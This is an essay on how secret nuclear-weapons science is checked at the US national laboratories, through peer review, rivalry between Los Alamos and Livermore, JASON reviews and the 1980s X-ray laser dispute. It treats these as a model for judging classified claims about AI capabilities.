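# Scientific review inside secret nuclear weapons laboratories, and whether it could make secret AI findings credible

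## How science is checked when it cannot be published

Three laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, do most of the physics, chemistry and engineering that the United States uses to design its nuclear warheads and judge whether they still work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, funds and oversees them. Secrecy law bars their scientists from publishing their central results, so over several decades the laboratories and the government have built substitutes for open scrutiny: rival design teams, reviews by one laboratory of another's work, outside advisers with security clearances, and a yearly statement to the President on the condition of the stockpile.

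How well those substitutes have worked also matters for a newer problem, secret findings about AI. An AI company or a government agency may announce that a model can, or cannot, give serious help towards large-scale harm, and may withhold the evidence because publishing it would help someone do the harm. Readers can't check such a dangerous-capability claim against the evidence, much as they can't check a claim about a warhead.

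### What classification removes

Open science relies on publication, replication and critics whom nobody appointed. A research group publishes its methods and results so that any competent stranger can read them and other groups can check them. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes between reproducing the computation with the original data and running the study again to see whether the finding returns. Arvin Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook for the officials who decide what the Energy Department must keep secret, that peers evaluate each small addition to knowledge, and usually repeat it, before they rely on it. Researchers cannot choose who criticizes their published results, and the person who finds an error may be a graduate student on another continent who wants to build a reputation.

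Classification damages some of these checks more than others. Publication survives in a reduced form. In *Secret Science*, the historian Peter Westwick (2000) describes a classified community in the national laboratories, with its own secret conferences, publications and interlocking committees. Other secret fields have done something similar. *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*, a note from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a classified journal that US intelligence agencies founded in 2013. Replication survives where the government will pay for a second team with the same clearances and comparable tools. Uninvited criticism disappears, because nobody can read a secret report unless an official has granted access, which means that officials in effect choose every possible critic.

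Quist ranks the resulting errors among the most expensive consequences of secrecy. A classified report reaches few readers, and possibly none of them has the expertise to review it rigorously. Researchers may pursue a dead end for longer, and standards may slip in a field that has no contact with the best outside scientists. Access is restricted even within a laboratory. Officials grant it according to "need to know", so a clearance alone does not entitle anyone to a given document, and a scientist may be unable to discuss a problem with an equally cleared colleague in another group. *Working with Secrets*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, reprints extracts from Debra Rosenthal's 1990 book on the laboratories. In one of them, a young Los Alamos weapons designer complains, "There's no jury. People can do very bad technical work here and nobody knows." This was one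 disgruntled employee's view, from before the laboratories strengthened their reviews.

The harm from all this is hard to measure, because nobody can count undetected errors in files that few people read. Quist gives reasons to expect more mistakes in secret work but no error rate. In *Removing Knowledge*, the historian of science Peter Galison (2004) goes further, arguing that the government spent billions of dollars on projects that could not have survived open international review, including the atomic airplane and the X-ray laser. That is a judgement about what would have happened, and many openly debated projects have also failed at great expense.

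Secret research can be partly checked by reviewing the same scientists' unclassified work. At a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *National Laboratories and Universities* (2005), Jill Trewhella argued that researchers in secret programmes must also compete for grants and publish in unclassified science, so that the wider community can vet their basic ideas and approaches. This tests the researchers and their general methods, but not their secret results.

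### The laboratories and who may see their data

The division of work among the three laboratories largely determines who can check whom. Los Alamos, opened in 1943, and Livermore, opened in 1952, each design nuclear explosive packages, the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. Sandia, which began as a division of Los Alamos and became a separate laboratory in 1949, designs the non-nuclear parts. In 1956 it added a branch in Livermore, California, to support the Livermore laboratory's designs. For most of the Cold War, the country therefore had two warhead teams: Los Alamos with Sandia's New Mexico staff, and Livermore with Sandia's California staff.

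The two teams were never completely separate, because both used the same Sandia component groups in Albuquerque. There was only one radar group, for instance, and one neutron generator group, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a study that Congress ordered. A mistake in a shared component could presumably have reached both teams' warheads.

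Few people may see what these teams produce. Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, as Galison explains, nuclear weapons knowledge is "born secret", so no official has to stamp it. A physicist without a clearance who thinks of a new warhead mechanism and writes it down may not, strictly speaking, possess the resulting page. Access to weapons data requires an Energy Department Q clearance and a need to know the particular matter. A cleared reviewer, meaning one whom the government permits to see the secret evidence, has always had to meet both requirements.

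### The end of testing in 1992

Until 1992, the laboratories could check a weapon design by exploding the device, a test that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, or about 22 a year, by the official count in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The National Academies call a nuclear test "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'" of a design, and add that results sometimes differed strikingly from the best predictions of the time. With testing available, the laboratories held extensive peer reviews less often and less formally than they do now.

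Congress passed a temporary moratorium on underground nuclear testing in 1992, and President George H. W. Bush signed it. President Clinton reportedly continued it the following year and set up the stockpile stewardship programme, which aims to maintain confidence in the warheads without exploding any. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests, but successive presidents kept to the halt. The 1992 law lifts its ban once a foreign state tests after September 1996, and several have, so the halt now rests more on policy than on statute. President Trump suggested in October and November 2025 that American tests might restart. In May 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the country had no need to resume them, as the trade newsletter ExchangeMonitor reported in *Wright* (2026), though he and the head of the NNSA both acknowledged that the President could choose to.

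The laboratories instead have evidence about parts of the problem. They keep the records of past tests. They also conduct subcritical experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction and so produce no nuclear yield. The Congressional Research Service counts 34 of these between the start of the moratorium and May 2024. The laboratories also run computer simulations. The NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams (2026), put the peak speed of its El Capitan supercomputer at 1.8 quintillion calculations per second in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*.

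Someone still has to decide whether the parts would work together as a warhead. In the House Armed Services Committee's printed hearing *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (2016), Paul Peercy, a co-chair of the Academies' committee, said that the two design laboratories' models give different answers, which leaves open which is right. The other co-chair, Jill Dahlburg, said that without comparing your work with experiment "you can delude yourself very easily". A nuclear test could once have settled such a disagreement, at least for the device tested. Since 1992 experts have had to rely on judgement, which other experts then have to assess. Sandia is better off because it can still test its non-nuclear parts.

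The people who trained their judgement on nuclear tests are also leaving as the work grows. In 2015 the National Academies expected that in about a decade the two design laboratories would have no staff left with hands-on experience of weapon design and testing. Williams told senators that the NNSA would concentrate on weapons production, would no longer define itself solely as a scientific steward, and intended to demonstrate novel systems within two years. The designers of those systems will have less test experience to draw on than any of their predecessors had.

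### Peers, experts and competitors

People at the laboratories and elsewhere use the word "review" loosely, so the National Academies committee wrote its own definitions. In traditional peer review, the reviewers are independent of the work and could have done it themselves. Red teaming is a harsher form in which the reviewers actively look for serious flaws. Outside expert review brings in specialists on some or all of the technical parts of the work, usually from outside the laboratories but with security clearances. The committee's example is JASON, an independent group of mostly academic scientists who study technical questions for the government. The committee does not regard JASON's members as peers because they may come from disciplines other than nuclear weapons and could not do the work under review.

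The requirement that a peer could have done the work is hard to meet. Only Los Alamos and Livermore design nuclear explosive packages in the United States, so a Los Alamos designer's independent peers work either in another group at Los Alamos or at Livermore. No single rival makes everything Sandia makes, but private firms together make the whole range of its components, as Peercy told the House Armed Services Committee.

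A true peer is not necessarily a better critic than an expert in a related subject. The peer can rerun the whole calculation, but has probably learned the same habits of thought as the designer. The related expert may spot an error of metallurgy or statistics that weapons designers no longer notice, but has to take more of the surrounding argument on trust.

The same two laboratories also take part in design competitions, in which independent teams each design a warhead for the same military requirement and the government chooses one. The National Academies state that this is "not a type of peer review", because the teams are trying to outdo each other rather than check the quality of each other's work. Two teams could compete for years without either examining the other's calculations. The National Academies also distinguish design studies, which end in paper analyses and simulations, from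 full competitions, in which the laboratories develop the winning design into a prototype. Under present policy, they could test that prototype only without nuclear yield.

The government relies on four checks. Los Alamos and Livermore compete, which gives each a motive to produce the better design and to find fault with the other's. In internal and interlaboratory peer review, calculations and experiments are examined by scientists who could have done the work themselves. In 2016 the co-chairs told Congress that each laboratory took part in some 800 weapons-related reviews a year, about half of them internal. Outside advisers such as JASON bring knowledge from other fields and have no warhead design of their own to defend. In the annual assessment, the laboratory directors report to the President on whether each warhead type is safe and reliable and whether any needs a nuclear test.

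The Academies' committee found peer review at the laboratories "healthy and robust". Its members all held clearances and could discuss specific details in classified session. But the NNSA paid for the study, and the committee relied on each laboratory to choose suitable speakers and topics. Peercy told the House Armed Services Committee that some of the report's outside reviewers had not fully supported its conclusions, though Dahlburg thought the final text accommodated all of their comments. Representative Jim Cooper asked to read those comments but was refused because the Academies keep them confidential.

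### Two audiences

A finding that rests on secret evidence may have to persuade both officials who can examine that evidence and outsiders who cannot. Early in 2026 the US government released details of what it believes was a secret Chinese nuclear test at the Lop Nur site in June 2020. According to the NNSA (2026), the test was "decoupled", meaning that the device went off inside a large underground chamber, which muffles the seismic signal. China calls the accusation groundless. An official with the right clearance can ask to see the intelligence, question the analysts and get a second opinion. One outside expert, who thought that a natural event was still possible, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that "We can't really confirm or deny" a test. Outsiders would see little of a decoupled test, so the thin public record is only weak evidence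 against the accusation and no evidence for it.

Members of the public who cannot see the evidence can judge only the people involved and the procedure. They can ask who did the checking, who paid for it, whether the reviewers saw everything they asked for, and whether anyone would have heard if the reviewers had disagreed. Access to the evidence depends on clearance and need to know, which high office does not always bring. Quist observes that officials can keep a matter from most members of Congress as well as from citizens, reasoning that anyone who knew what insiders know would agree with them.

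The public does not automatically trust a finding because officials with security clearances do, and officials who assume otherwise can lose the trust they had. Quist thinks needless secrecy about radioactive fallout from the nuclear tests of the 1950s and 1960s probably did much to destroy the public standing of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons programme.

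## Design competition between Los Alamos and Livermore

Los Alamos had no American rival for its first nine years, but there was some competition inside it. Scientists in the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, worked on two bomb designs in parallel, which the National Academies call the original design competition. The government added a second laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. Supporters of the new laboratory mainly wanted a hydrogen bomb sooner, and better scrutiny of secret work was at most a secondary reason.

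### Why the government founded Livermore

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949. The following January, President Truman decided to develop a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses nuclear fusion. Edward Teller, the physicist who campaigned hardest for it, believed that Los Alamos was not doing enough, and the Air Force sided with him. According to Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020), the Army and Navy were also straining Los Alamos with demands for smaller battlefield weapons. It also reports that the Air Force tried to set up a laboratory near Chicago with the University of Illinois. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, and Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, led the opposition.

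Livermore's own historian considers the usual story of the laboratory's founding partisan and incomplete. In that story, Teller and the Air Force overcome a complacent commission. *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993) traces the decision partly to two projects at the Berkeley laboratory of the physicist Ernest Lawrence, both unrelated to founding a rival to Los Alamos. One was a huge particle accelerator for making bomb materials. Its prototype, 60 feet long and 60 feet across, was too big for Berkeley, so in 1950 Lawrence's team put it on a disused naval air station at Livermore. The machine never ran without trouble, prospectors found plenty of uranium in Colorado, and the commission ended the programme in August 1952, but the site remained. The other project was an experiment to measure the temperature of burning fusion fuel during a Pacific test in May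 1951. It succeeded and brought a group of young Berkeley physicists to the commission's notice.

In December 1951 Thomas Murray, one of the five commissioners, approached Lawrence about a second laboratory near Berkeley. Lawrence sent Herbert York, a former student who had co-directed the Pacific experiment, to consult the idea's supporters. Teller wanted something grander but didn't object. Oppenheimer and Dean later testified that they had changed their minds, at least in part because Livermore already had buildings and a staff. The laboratory opened in September 1952 as a branch of Lawrence's, with 123 people, about 50 of them still working in Berkeley, and a projected budget of $600,000.

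Accounts differ on whether Livermore was founded to compete with Los Alamos. The National Academies write that Livermore's charter was to pursue designs deliberately different from those of Los Alamos, partly to reduce the risk of groupthink. Mark Herrmann, who directs weapons physics and design at Livermore, told Bartman that the laboratory was "explicitly founded to provide competition" (*Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, 2023, published by Los Alamos). The planning papers that Hacker found are vaguer. York's first formal plan was for 81 staff who would mostly make measurements for Los Alamos and would also "contribute to longer range development of new ideas". Neither the university that ran the laboratory nor the commission put much effort into a mission statement. Hacker's account is probably more accurate, because he worked from documents of the time. It seems that the rivalry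 developed within a few years of the founding and that people later remembered it as the original plan.

Livermore's novices took up ideas that Los Alamos had passed over, and the first results were bad. Their designs, tested in Nevada in 1953 and at Bikini in the Pacific in 1954, produced yields so far below expectation that onlookers called them "fizzles". Los Alamos scientists were delighted, Bartman writes, in part because the press had wrongly credited Livermore with the first successful hydrogen bomb test. But the failures hardly slowed the new laboratory, because its funders wanted a second laboratory. By September 1954 it had well over a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million, and from 1955 its designs began to work. The tests exposed the faults in the early designs, and there is no sign that anyone at Los Alamos had caught them beforehand.

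### From military requirement to warhead

A competition started when the armed services specified the kind of warhead they needed. Each design laboratory then developed its own nuclear explosive package, alongside the Sandia staff attached to it, and checked the physics in internal reviews. Engineers turned each paper design into parts that a factory could make, then assembled a prototype. The laboratories exploded prototypes underground in Nevada, generally testing only the nuclear explosive package.

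If a device performed worse than expected, the three laboratories shared the results and looked for the flaw. The government picked a design, and the production plants then had to show that they could build it in quantity. According to Cochran and McKinzie, analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, the last formal step was for the laboratory director to certify the weapon by signing a final development report. So the head of the laboratory that produced the winning design also vouched for it.

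In practice, many nuclear tests fell outside this sequence because they were experiments on new ideas, not tied to a particular warhead. The designers used the data to correct their computer models.

The National Academies count more than 50 formal competitions between the two design laboratories during the Cold War. Their committee identified six things that made weapon design work in those years:

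- competent staff with good judgement;
- two teams with overlapping expertise and different technical approaches;
- a habit of extensive internal review;
- vigorous competitions that ended in weapons the military fielded;
- a strong sense of foreign threat;
- nuclear tests, which gave designers a definitive answer.

The committee compiled this list from discussions with laboratory experts and its members' own experience. It did not compare competitive programmes with uncompetitive ones, so the list is informed opinion about what mattered, and the committee did not estimate how much each item contributed. It also wrote that every item except testing is "largely available" today, which is hard to reconcile with its finding in the same report that the laboratories had held no full design competition since 1992.

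### What the rivalry rewarded

The two laboratories had almost identical missions but went about them quite differently. Sybil Francis looked for the reason in their joint history in *Warhead politics* (1995), a doctoral thesis in political science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the thesis, four influences shaped what each laboratory did: military demand for weapons, an informal rule against duplicating the other's work, support in Congress for competition, and Livermore's status as the "second lab".

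Together, these explain much of why Livermore gambled. If the newer laboratory had offered the Navy a slightly improved Los Alamos bomb, it would have broken the rule against duplication and given Congress little reason to pay for two laboratories. It had to offer something that Los Alamos could not or would not. Los Alamos already had working weapons and a reputation to protect, so it had less to gain from a long shot.

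The best-known example is Teller's announcement at a Navy conference in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in 1956 that within five years Livermore could design a one-megaton warhead, equal to a million tons of TNT, small enough for a submarine-launched missile. It would have to be less than a tenth the size of any comparable existing weapon. In Slate's *A Nuclear Family Rivalry*, Bruce Goodwin, a later head of Livermore's weapons programme, called this a "name that tune" moment, after the television game in which contestants bid to recognize a song from fewer and fewer notes. Livermore succeeded, and in 1960 the Navy deployed the first Polaris missiles with the laboratory's W47 warhead. In its magazine, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2002) credited that success with setting the tone for its later research, and described scientists who risked their credibility in search of the best solution.

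The laboratories improved what their customers, the armed services, asked for. For much of the Cold War this meant more yield from a smaller, lighter warhead. Later it also meant safety, and the National Academies credit competition with helping to produce insensitive high explosive, a conventional explosive that is much harder to set off by accident.

In an interview in *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (Markoff, 2011), Francis later said that competition between the laboratories was at least as significant as competition with the Soviet Union in driving innovation in the arms race. She described Livermore's approach as less conservative and more entrepreneurial than that of Los Alamos, and had found a photograph of a Livermore weapons developer eating lunch on top of a suitcase bomb. Francis did her research at Livermore, which also issued the thesis as one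 of its own reports, so she saw more of Livermore than of Los Alamos. However, a laboratory concerned about its image would probably not have chosen her conclusion about the arms race. Her comparison with the Soviet Union is difficult to test, because without a Soviet threat neither laboratory would have had the same customers.

### Did rivalry or testing produce the quality?

Teller said of a dispute in the 1970s that "The laboratories need each other to keep each other honest". Many people at both laboratories believe this, and the National Academies' committee, which strongly endorsed design competition, took much the same view. But all the Cold War competitions took place while the laboratories could also test their designs by exploding them. The committee counts 1,032 American tests, slightly below the official total, probably because it leaves out the joint British tests in Nevada after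 1962. With so many tests, a bad design had a good chance of being exposed whether or not the rival laboratory had looked at it.

Rivalry with Los Alamos led Livermore to try unfamiliar ideas, and tests, including its early fizzles, showed which ones failed. A single laboratory with a thousand tests would probably still have produced warheads that exploded, though perhaps heavier ones, and later. If two laboratories had competed without tests, they would have produced a greater variety of designs but had a much harder time telling the good from the bad.

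The committee, however, calls nuclear testing a crude form of validation, because an explosion showed whether a particular device worked but seldom why, and could not show how the weapon would behave after decades in storage. A rival designer who had worked on the same problem with different methods might be able to explain the result. The committee argues that nuclear tests would have revealed few, if any, of the problems that reviewers at the laboratories have uncovered in more recent work.

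No public count exists of the flaws that one laboratory found in the other's designs before a test exposed them. The limited peer review between the laboratories before 1992 tended to follow a failed test, though Los Alamos did show that one famous Livermore concept, a bomb-powered X-ray laser, was infeasible. The record therefore supports the claim that rivalry produced bolder and often better designs much more strongly than the claim that rivals caught each other's mistakes.

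The W88, a Los Alamos warhead for submarine-launched missiles, could be a counterexample. A Washington Monthly article describes criticism of the design from Livermore and includes the view of Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore's weapons scientists, that rivals expose each other's faults. The National Academies' account of the W88 competition is a better source, because the committee's members had clearances and could question the designers. According to it, the requirement stressed a smaller warhead with a reliable yield, and both laboratories achieved notable reductions in size. It doesn't mention any objection from Livermore. That omission doesn't disprove the magazine's story, since the committee was describing the benefits of competition and much of the detail would be secret, but there is little public evidence for the criticism.

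Even if a complaint was well documented, an outsider without access to the calculations could not have told whether it was a sound warning or a grudge. The losing team knows the subject better than almost anyone and has good reason to look for faults in the winning design, but it also has a motive to exaggerate them. Feelings between the laboratories could be strong. In the late 1980s, a Livermore weapons scientist joked to Gusterson that "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy".

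### What the rivals left alone

A competitor looks for faults in its rival's design that would help it win the contract. Livermore, for example, stood to gain by showing that a Los Alamos warhead was too heavy. But neither laboratory stood to gain by showing that the Navy did not need a new warhead, or that the country could manage with fewer nuclear tests, because both depended on new designs for work and on tests for evidence. Their agreement on these questions should therefore count for little more than the judgment of one laboratory.

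Greg Mello, who directs the Los Alamos Study Group, made a version of this complaint to a commission reviewing the national laboratories. Mello (2014) accepted that peer review is good but objected to excessive duplication, which he thought leads to "entrepreneurial mission inflation", meaning that two laboratories with overlapping skills will keep finding more work to do. Mello campaigns for disarmament and wants the laboratories to be smaller. The National Academies, by contrast, think this overlap is what makes genuine criticism possible. Both may be right, since a duplicate team can find errors in a warhead but also has a reason to seek more work to fund its salaries.

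The most serious challenge to the arrangement came in the mid-1990s, when the Galvin task force, an outside panel that reviewed the Energy Department's laboratories, recommended that Livermore's work on weapon design and engineering be phased down. The department promised to review the idea carefully and tied any timetable to the needs of the stockpile, and Livermore continued to design warheads.

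### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

In 2005 the government began a design contest that came close to a natural experiment, because the two laboratories were competing and could not run nuclear tests. *Nuclear Warheads*, a Congressional Research Service report (Medalia 2007), sets out the three options Congress had for keeping the stockpile usable for decades: extend the lives of existing warheads without testing, replace them with a new generation built without testing, or resume nuclear tests. The Reliable Replacement Warhead was the second option. Its backers hoped that a new design would give more confidence in long-term reliability than continued repairs to old warheads. *Rival U.S. Labs in Arms Race to Build Safer Nuclear Bomb*, in the Los Angeles Times, described it as the first new American nuclear bomb in two decades.

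Each laboratory worked with its usual Sandia partners, and a joint group from the Energy and Defense Departments oversaw both teams. According to an official account quoted in *Reliable Replacement Warhead*, an online reference article, the group examined whether each design could be manufactured, what it might cost, and whether the laboratories could certify it without a nuclear test.

According to the National Academies, each team then had to criticize the other's design at a large meeting attended by the designers, their managers, and staff from the NNSA and the Defense Department. The reviews led to substantive improvements in both designs, even though each team had already worked over its own. This is the best public evidence that rival designers can find weaknesses without a nuclear test. The evidence is limited, though, because it rests on experts from both sides agreeing that the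 designs had improved. Nobody built or exploded either warhead, so nobody found out whether the improved versions would have worked or what both teams had missed.

The meeting also did lasting damage. It took place fairly early and in front of the sponsors, before the two sides had had a chance to answer technical criticisms among themselves. A designer who first hears a serious objection in front of the sponsors is likely to defend the design first and think about the objection later. In 2015, about eight years after the contest, the Academies' committee reported that deep-seated bad feeling between the laboratories and mistrust of the NNSA persisted. By contrast, several laboratory directors attributed the success of a later system of mutual reviews to its having no winner or loser.

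The Academies' committee recommended a different order for any future contest. The NNSA should write down the requirements and selection criteria before work starts. The laboratories should then review each other's designs and answer the criticisms at the level of science and engineering before presenting the results to outside stakeholders. This would probably produce franker exchanges and better designs. One drawback, which the committee does not discuss, is that the officials choosing a design would see the candidates only after the rivals had settled their arguments. Unless someone kept a record of those arguments, the officials might never learn how serious they had been.

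The Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments, concluded in November 2006 that a replacement warhead for submarine missiles was feasible and should go on to a more detailed study of design and cost. The government chose Livermore to lead. World Politics Review's *Administration Moves Forward With Controversial New Nuclear Warhead* reported that the Livermore team meant to incorporate the superior technical features of the Los Alamos proposal.

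JASON, whose members had no stake in either design, then examined the plan for certifying the chosen one. The public summary of its 2007 review said that certification was not yet assured. JASON wanted the plan developed further, with more experiments and analysis of how the warhead might fail and of the effects of new manufacturing processes. This did not contradict the council, which had found the project feasible enough to continue. The contest had only chosen between two designs, and the better one could still fall short of what certification requires.

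Congress cancelled the programme before either team had completed the engineering or built a prototype. Much of the argument in Washington was about questions that no review of the designs could have settled, especially whether a new American warhead would encourage other countries to build more of their own. The competition was also not set up to weigh alternatives such as repairing the old warheads, because both laboratories were competing to design a new one.

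### Competition and shared work since 2007

The contests that followed were smaller. The laboratories studied a warhead for a new Air Force cruise missile, and competing designs for warheads that both Navy and Air Force missiles could carry. None of this work went beyond computer simulation, so the designers could not learn from it whether their parts could be machined. The National Academies' committee judged in 2015 that design competition, unlike peer review, was not robust. Its members worried most that nobody was practising the whole job, from an idea to a finished device good enough, in principle, for the stockpile.

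The committee proposed competitions, perhaps every five years, in which the laboratories would design and build a prototype and test it without nuclear yield. The tests could include implosions with inert material in place of the plutonium, which show whether the conventional explosive works as intended. Each competition would occupy a few dozen laboratory staff, more in the first year, and the prototype would never enter the stockpile. The committee expected opponents to say that the United States was preparing to build new weapons quickly and would start another arms race, much as they had said about the Reliable Replacement Warhead. It answered that Congress had already authorized prototypes for a different purpose, to help intelligence agencies understand foreign weapons. That is a fair legal point, but foreign governments still couldn't tell from the authorization what the prototypes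 are for.

The two laboratories have largely shared more recent work. In 2023 Livermore was leading work on the W87-1, a warhead for the Air Force's next land-based missile, with production planned for 2030. The W87-1 is based on earlier stockpile designs, but it will be the first warhead since the end of the Cold War in which every part is newly made. Los Alamos is to supply the detonators and the pits, which are the plutonium cores of the first stage, and it also reviews the design. Because Los Alamos makes part of the warhead, it is a less detached critic than it was in the 1980s, though it may also know more about what can go wrong.

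The laboratories have tried to preserve some independence inside this partnership. They share time on Livermore's Sierra supercomputer equally with Sandia, but each writes its own weapons simulation codes, and Herrmann told Bartman that they keep the codes separate deliberately. If two separately written programs give the same answer, that answer is less likely to come from an error in only one of them. The National Academies had reported concern that this independence was eroding as staff moved between the laboratories and officials encouraged the laboratories to share codes and methods.

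A full competition would also need working factories. Scheber (2025) writes in *Responsive Infrastructure* that the American warhead production complex has not been fully operational since 1989. The NNSA's plan to demonstrate novel systems within two years will put designers and plants to work again, but the NNSA can assign each system to one laboratory without asking the other for a competing design.

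## The X-ray laser claims of the 1980s

During the 1980s Livermore worked on a weapon that would use a nuclear explosion to power X-ray lasers and destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The Livermore physicists Edward Teller and Lowell Wood gave senior officials glowing accounts of its prospects. Roy Woodruff, who managed the work, thought those accounts misleading and drafted two letters of correction, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, held them back. In the same years, scientists who reviewed the nuclear tests discovered that the programme had miscalculated the laser's power.

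The public record depends heavily on two inquiries by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress: *SDI Program* (1986) and *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988). Both are unclassified versions of secret briefings. In the second, the auditors replaced secret dates and figures with vague phrases in square brackets. For example, "in the foreseeable future" replaces the year Teller gave for a result he expected.

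### A laser powered by a bomb

A laser amplifies light. An energy source, called the pump, excites the atoms of a material, and light passing through the material makes them release more light of the same colour in the same direction. X-rays are much harder to amplify than visible light, because the excited atoms lose their energy faster and the pump must deliver far more energy in far less time. A nuclear bomb can do that, and Jeff Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser* traces the idea of using one as the pump to a walk that Wood and a colleague, George Chapline, took in the hills above Livermore in the early 1970s.

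The magazine Aviation Week published a leaked version of the design in 1981. About 50 thin rods, each one to two and a half metres long, would surround a single bomb in space, and each would point at a different missile hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. The bomb's X-rays would excite the rods, which would emit beams for a few billionths of a second before the blast destroyed them. Sceptics wondered how anyone could keep all the rods steadily aimed at moving missiles.

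The X-ray laser appealed for missile defence because one explosion might stop dozens of missiles. In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", and Teller wanted the X-ray laser at its centre. The laser mattered even to people who doubted that the United States would ever deploy it, because a Soviet version could have attacked American satellites. The designers of any space-based defence therefore needed to know whether such a weapon was possible. The Energy Department argued that it could judge the Soviet threat only by doing the research itself. A disappointing test could do little to weaken that argument, since a failure at Livermore did not prove that a different Soviet design would fail.

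Much depended on the laser's brightness, which is the power of the beam divided by the solid angle into which it spreads. Doubling the power doubles the brightness, and halving the beam's angular width quadruples it. Livermore called its first design Excalibur and set a brightness goal for it. In 1984, theoretical work on a different idea led to Super-Excalibur, a design with a much higher brightness goal.

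Livermore could test its X-ray lasers only in underground nuclear explosions. An equipment failure spoiled the first attempt in 1978. Two designs worked in November 1980. Sensors failed in a March 1983 test, but the Romano test succeeded on 16 December 1983.

### The letters and the unsent corrections

Six days after Romano, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three factors measured in a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions. He also said he thought the programme was ready for engineering. Someone leaked the letter to Woodruff, according to Sacramento Bee reporter Deborah Blum's account in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1989).

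Woodruff drafted a letter to Keyworth, dated 28 December, to "mitigate" what he considered premature conclusions. He wanted to change the disputed phrase to "solid qualitative agreement". Livermore's scientists predicted each test with computer models, and a close match between prediction and measurement suggested that they understood the physics. "Quantitative" agreement meant a closer match than "qualitative" agreement, but GAO found no accepted figure that separated the two. Two honest scientists could therefore have described the same results with different words, and Keyworth could not have learned from either word how far the measurements were from the predictions.

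Teller and Woodruff disagreed more clearly about whether the X-ray laser was ready for engineering. Teller, a theorist, thought the basic scientific question was whether anyone could make such a laser work at all. He believed Livermore had done so and that the rest was engineering. Woodruff replied that many physics questions remained open and that nobody could assess a weapon until Livermore had done further critical experiments, including some on how the laser's performance changed with scale. George Miller, who later succeeded Woodruff, told GAO that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not.

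Batzel preferred that Woodruff not send his letter. Keyworth had led the physics division at Los Alamos and already knew about the programme. Batzel thought Keyworth would read Teller's letter as the work of a theorist and known "technical optimist", and would not be misled.

Woodruff did reach Keyworth by other means. In January 1984 he sent Keyworth and other officials a memorandum on the state of the programme, and in February he met Keyworth briefly and, by his own account, clarified Teller's letter. The memorandum is awkward for Woodruff's case because in it he described two of Teller's three factors as being in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions", which is at least as strong as the phrase he had objected to. But he also wrote that nobody could determine the laser's potential as a weapon without more experiments.

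On 28 December 1984 Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. He told McFarlane that with moderate support and "considerable luck" Livermore might achieve Super-Excalibur, in principle, within a few years. He wrote to Nitze that a single laser module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the whole Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles flew into its field of view. By then Livermore had begun experiments on possible components, but Super-Excalibur was mainly a theoretical concept, and the laboratory had not tried it in a nuclear test.

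In his second letter, dated 31 January 1985, Woodruff told Nitze that Livermore had neither the understanding nor the data to quantify such a possibility. He added that even after the first design reached its brightness goal, a complete weapon system would take more years and several billion dollars.

Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send his letter. He told GAO that he had no problem with Woodruff's comments on the laser, but that Woodruff was discussing budgets and asking an arms negotiator for money, and such requests should go through the Energy Department. He also pointed out that nothing in Teller's letters broke the laws of physics and that they contained many qualifiers. He wanted Woodruff to make his case to Nitze in person. Woodruff did so for about two hours on 7 February and went through Teller's letter in detail, but left nothing in writing. He assumed Batzel would also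 object to a letter to McFarlane, so he never wrote one. Later that month he met two members of McFarlane's staff, but the laser did not come up.

The table compares the disputed claims with Woodruff's wording and with what GAO found in the laboratory's official plans and briefings.

| Subject | Teller | Woodruff's unsent letters | Official statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results, 1983 | "Essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions on three factors | "Solid qualitative agreement" | Two factors in "excellent quantitative agreement", the third in "solid qualitative agreement" |
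| Next stage, 1983 | Ready for engineering | Not ready for engineering | More experiments needed to judge feasibility |
| Excalibur's brightness goal, 1984 | Expected in the foreseeable future | Not this century at current funding, but in the foreseeable future with about $150 million a year for several years | Dates generally in line with Teller's, assuming support that never came |
| One Super-Excalibur module against all Soviet land-based missiles, 1984 | Potentially able to shoot them down | "Not impossible, but very unlikely" | The higher brightness goal, with no date; GAO did not search for the missile claim |

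### Errors in the measurements

On 23 April 1985 Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, and the agency's general counsel. He said that an X-ray laser could have a certain number of independently aimable beams, and that nuclear tests had achieved a certain laser energy and efficiency. Woodruff disputed all three claims. He thought that Livermore had not produced that much energy, and that the efficiency figure did not show that a weapon was possible because it described a single beam. He also complained that Wood's illustrations made a theoretical calculation look like a reliable machine. He could not get a meeting with Casey, but he gave his view to most of the other officials who had received copies.

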